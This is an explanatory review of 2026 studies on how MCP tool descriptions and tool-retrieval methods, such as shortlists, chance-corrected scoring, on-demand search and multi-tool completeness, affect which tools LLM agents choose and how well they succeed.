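Two studies from February 2026 examined the tool descriptions that developers publish. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) covered 856 tools from 103 MCP servers. ("Smell" is programmers' slang for a sign of poor design.) Three language models scored each description from 1 to 5 on six points: purpose, guidance on when to use the tool, limitations, parameters, completeness and examples. An average below 3 on any point counted as a fault.

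By this standard, 97.1% of the descriptions had at least one fault. That figure depends heavily on the standard, which counts missing examples as a fault. Hasan and colleagues later found that removing examples did no measurable harm. More worryingly, 56% of the descriptions did not make the tool's purpose clear.

In one example, the description of a tool for looking up share prices required either a period or a start and end, but did not name the start and end parameters or give a date format. A model asked about one month could fall back on the period setting and download several years of prices. A version with two named date fields solved the problem.

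Hasan and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the descriptions to cover all six points, and tested agents on an existing set of tasks. The rewrites raised task success by a median of 5.85 percentage points, but agents took 67% more steps and results got worse in one case out of six. Shorter rewrites that covered only some of the six points often did as well as the full ones, though the best combination varied with the model and the type of task.

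Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, covered many more servers (10,831). They found repeated tool names in 73% of them and wrong explanations of parameters in 3,449 (32%). When equivalent servers competed, a server whose description met their standard was chosen 72% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

This gives providers a strong reason to improve their descriptions, but the user gains little when the rival servers would have done the job equally well. The advantage may not last. In Li and colleagues' email task, a fuller description helped three of the models when few competing tools had one. When most tools had one, the benefit vanished, and Gemini favoured the shorter text.

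### Choosing a shortlist

Better descriptions are usually longer, and the model has to process all of them. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) gives the example of five MCP servers with 58 tools. The text describing these tools took up about 55,000 tokens (the word fragments a model processes) before the user had typed anything.

The usual solution is retrieval, in which another program first picks a shortlist of tools and passes only those to the model. The program may look for words that the request and a tool's description have in common, or it may use an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program computes the numbers for every tool's description in advance, computes them for each request as it arrives, and returns the tools with the closest match.

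Mudunuri, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models*, tried the second method on 121 tools and 140 requests. A shortlist of three included at least one relevant tool for 97.1% of requests, and the search took less than a tenth of a second. But those shortlists held on average only 59.6% of the relevant tools. With ten tools the figure was 90.6%. (The paper reports a 99.6% saving in tokens whether the list has one tool or ten. This can't be right for both, since ten tools out of 121 would normally account for about 8% of the text.)

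### Correcting for chance

A long shortlist is more likely to include the right tool, but so is a long list drawn at random. Researchers at Meta therefore use a measure called Bits-over-Random, which compares the two:

score = log₂(P_obs ÷ P_rand)

P_obs is the share of requests for which the shortlist includes at least one relevant tool. P_rand is the share that a random list of the same length would achieve. If there are N tools, of which R are relevant, and the list has K places, then

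P_rand = 1 − C(N − R, K) ÷ C(N, K)

where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K things from N. A score of 0 means no better than chance, and each additional point, or bit, means twice as good.

Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, apply this to Anthropic's 58 tools and assume that four of them are relevant to a request. A random list of five misses all four with probability

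(53 × 52 × 51 × 50) ÷ (58 × 57 × 56 × 55) = 0.69

so it includes at least one with probability 0.31. A perfect retriever, with P_obs equal to 1, would score log₂(1 ÷ 0.31) = 1.69. One that succeeded for 90% of requests would score 1.54.

| Tools shown | Chance that a random list includes a relevant tool | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9% | 3.86 |
| 5 | 31.0% | 1.69 |
| 20 | 82.6% | 0.28 |
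| 58 | 100% | 0 |

Showing all 58 tools always scores zero, because a random list of 58 tools is the same list. The zero therefore doesn't measure how well a model chooses among them. Repantis and colleagues nonetheless say their measure predicts wrong tool choices, which Anthropic lists among the most common failures, though they add that this prediction still needs testing with working agents. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 79.5% with every tool in view, when the measure would have been zero.

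### Five tools or fewer?

A second Meta paper, *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, May 2026), tests the effect on a model's choices. For each request, a word-matching program ranked 370 functions pooled from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. A small program, trained by trial and error, then went down the ranking and decided after each function whether to stop. Its reward was based on the chance-corrected measure. Finding the one right function in a list of two earned log₂(370 ÷ 2) = 7.5 points, and finding it in a list of five earned 6.2.

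Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the resulting list for each of 120 requests and had to choose exactly one function.

| List | Average length | Right tool on the list | Claude chose it when it was there | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 2.2 | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| Always five | 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |
| Always one | 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |

Claude chose correctly 93.1% of the time with adaptive lists and 87.1% with a fixed list of five tools, but these percentages exclude requests where the right tool was missing from the list. Across all requests, Claude made 88 correct choices with the fixed list and 86 with adaptive lists.

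The contrast is greater for the 23 requests of medium difficulty, where the right tool ranked second to fifth. When the adaptive list included the right tool, Claude chose it 76.8% of the time, compared with 60.9% for the fixed list of five tools. But the adaptive lists included the right tool for only 62.3% of these requests, so Claude chose correctly for about 11 of the 23, compared with 14 with the fixed list. The two percentages also cover different sets of requests, and the 76.8% may exclude the harder ones because the adaptive program stopped too early on them.

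The 78 easy requests allow a fairer comparison because the right tool ranked first and so was on every list. Claude got about 75 right with adaptive lists and 74 with five tools. Extra tools probably cause some confusion, but this experiment gives little reason to cut a list from five to two, and it suggests that a list of one is too short.

### Searching on demand

A model given a fixed shortlist can't use a tool that was left off it. In Anthropic's alternative, the model starts with a search tool and perhaps a few tools it uses often. When it needs another tool, it writes a query, and the system loads the full descriptions of the tools that match. In Anthropic's example, this reduced the text the model starts with from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700.

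Accuracy rose too, from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. These are internal results for models that Anthropic has since replaced, and the newer model gained much less. Each search adds a step and some delay, so Anthropic sees less benefit for collections of fewer than ten tools. The search also matches queries against names and descriptions, so a tool with a vague description may never reach the model. Better descriptions therefore improve the search, and they use no tokens unless the model loads them.

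### When one tool is missing

Many requests need several tools, often because one tool supplies something another needs. For example, an agent may have to log in to a music service before it can play a song. If a retriever has a 90% chance of finding each tool and its misses are independent, it finds all the tools for a six-tool request only 53% of the time (0.9⁶).

In *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*, Zhang (2026) measured how often a list of up to 16 tools included every tool a request needed. One benchmark, AppWorld, had 345 requests and 456 functions from simulated everyday apps. The other, MCP-Bench, had 103 tasks and 257 real MCP tools. Most requests needed six or more tools.

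| Method | Complete lists, AppWorld | Complete lists, MCP-Bench | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 0% | 12.6% | No model calls |
| Matching meanings, better of two embedding models | 6.4% | 33.0% | No model calls |
| A language model splits the request into parts | 3.5% | 35.9% | One call, about 6 to 16 seconds |
| A language model browses the tools by category | 30.1% | 39.8% | 31 to 38 calls, about five minutes |
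| A retriever trained on similar requests | 32.8% | 58.3% | 75 to 90 labelled requests beforehand |

The two best methods failed differently. More than half of the functions that the trained retriever missed on AppWorld were just outside the list, ranked between 17th and 50th. The browsing model usually found the function named in the request, but stopped before collecting the functions that supplied its inputs.

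To test whether missing functions mattered, Zhang gave an agent the trained retriever's lists for 60 AppWorld tasks. The agent completed all 21 tasks whose lists had every necessary function, but only two of the other 39. It completed 26 of those 39 when it had exactly the right functions. Across all 60 tasks, it used about twice as many tokens with the retriever's lists as with the correct ones, partly because it kept trying unavailable functions.

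Zhang did not test giving the agent a full tool collection, although each one came to about 60,000 tokens and would have fitted in the model's context. No tools would have been missing, but every call would have had to include the whole collection. For a request with many steps, this may work better than a short list that can't grow. A middle option is to let the agent search for tools as it works, so that if it discovers it needs to log in, it can look for a login tool. The agent in Zhang's test could not do this.

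A program could also add the missing tools itself, by checking what each listed tool requires and finding another that supplies it. A classical planner does this with preconditions and effects. But the program would need a machine-readable description of what each tool returns, and none of the 257 tools in MCP-Bench has one.
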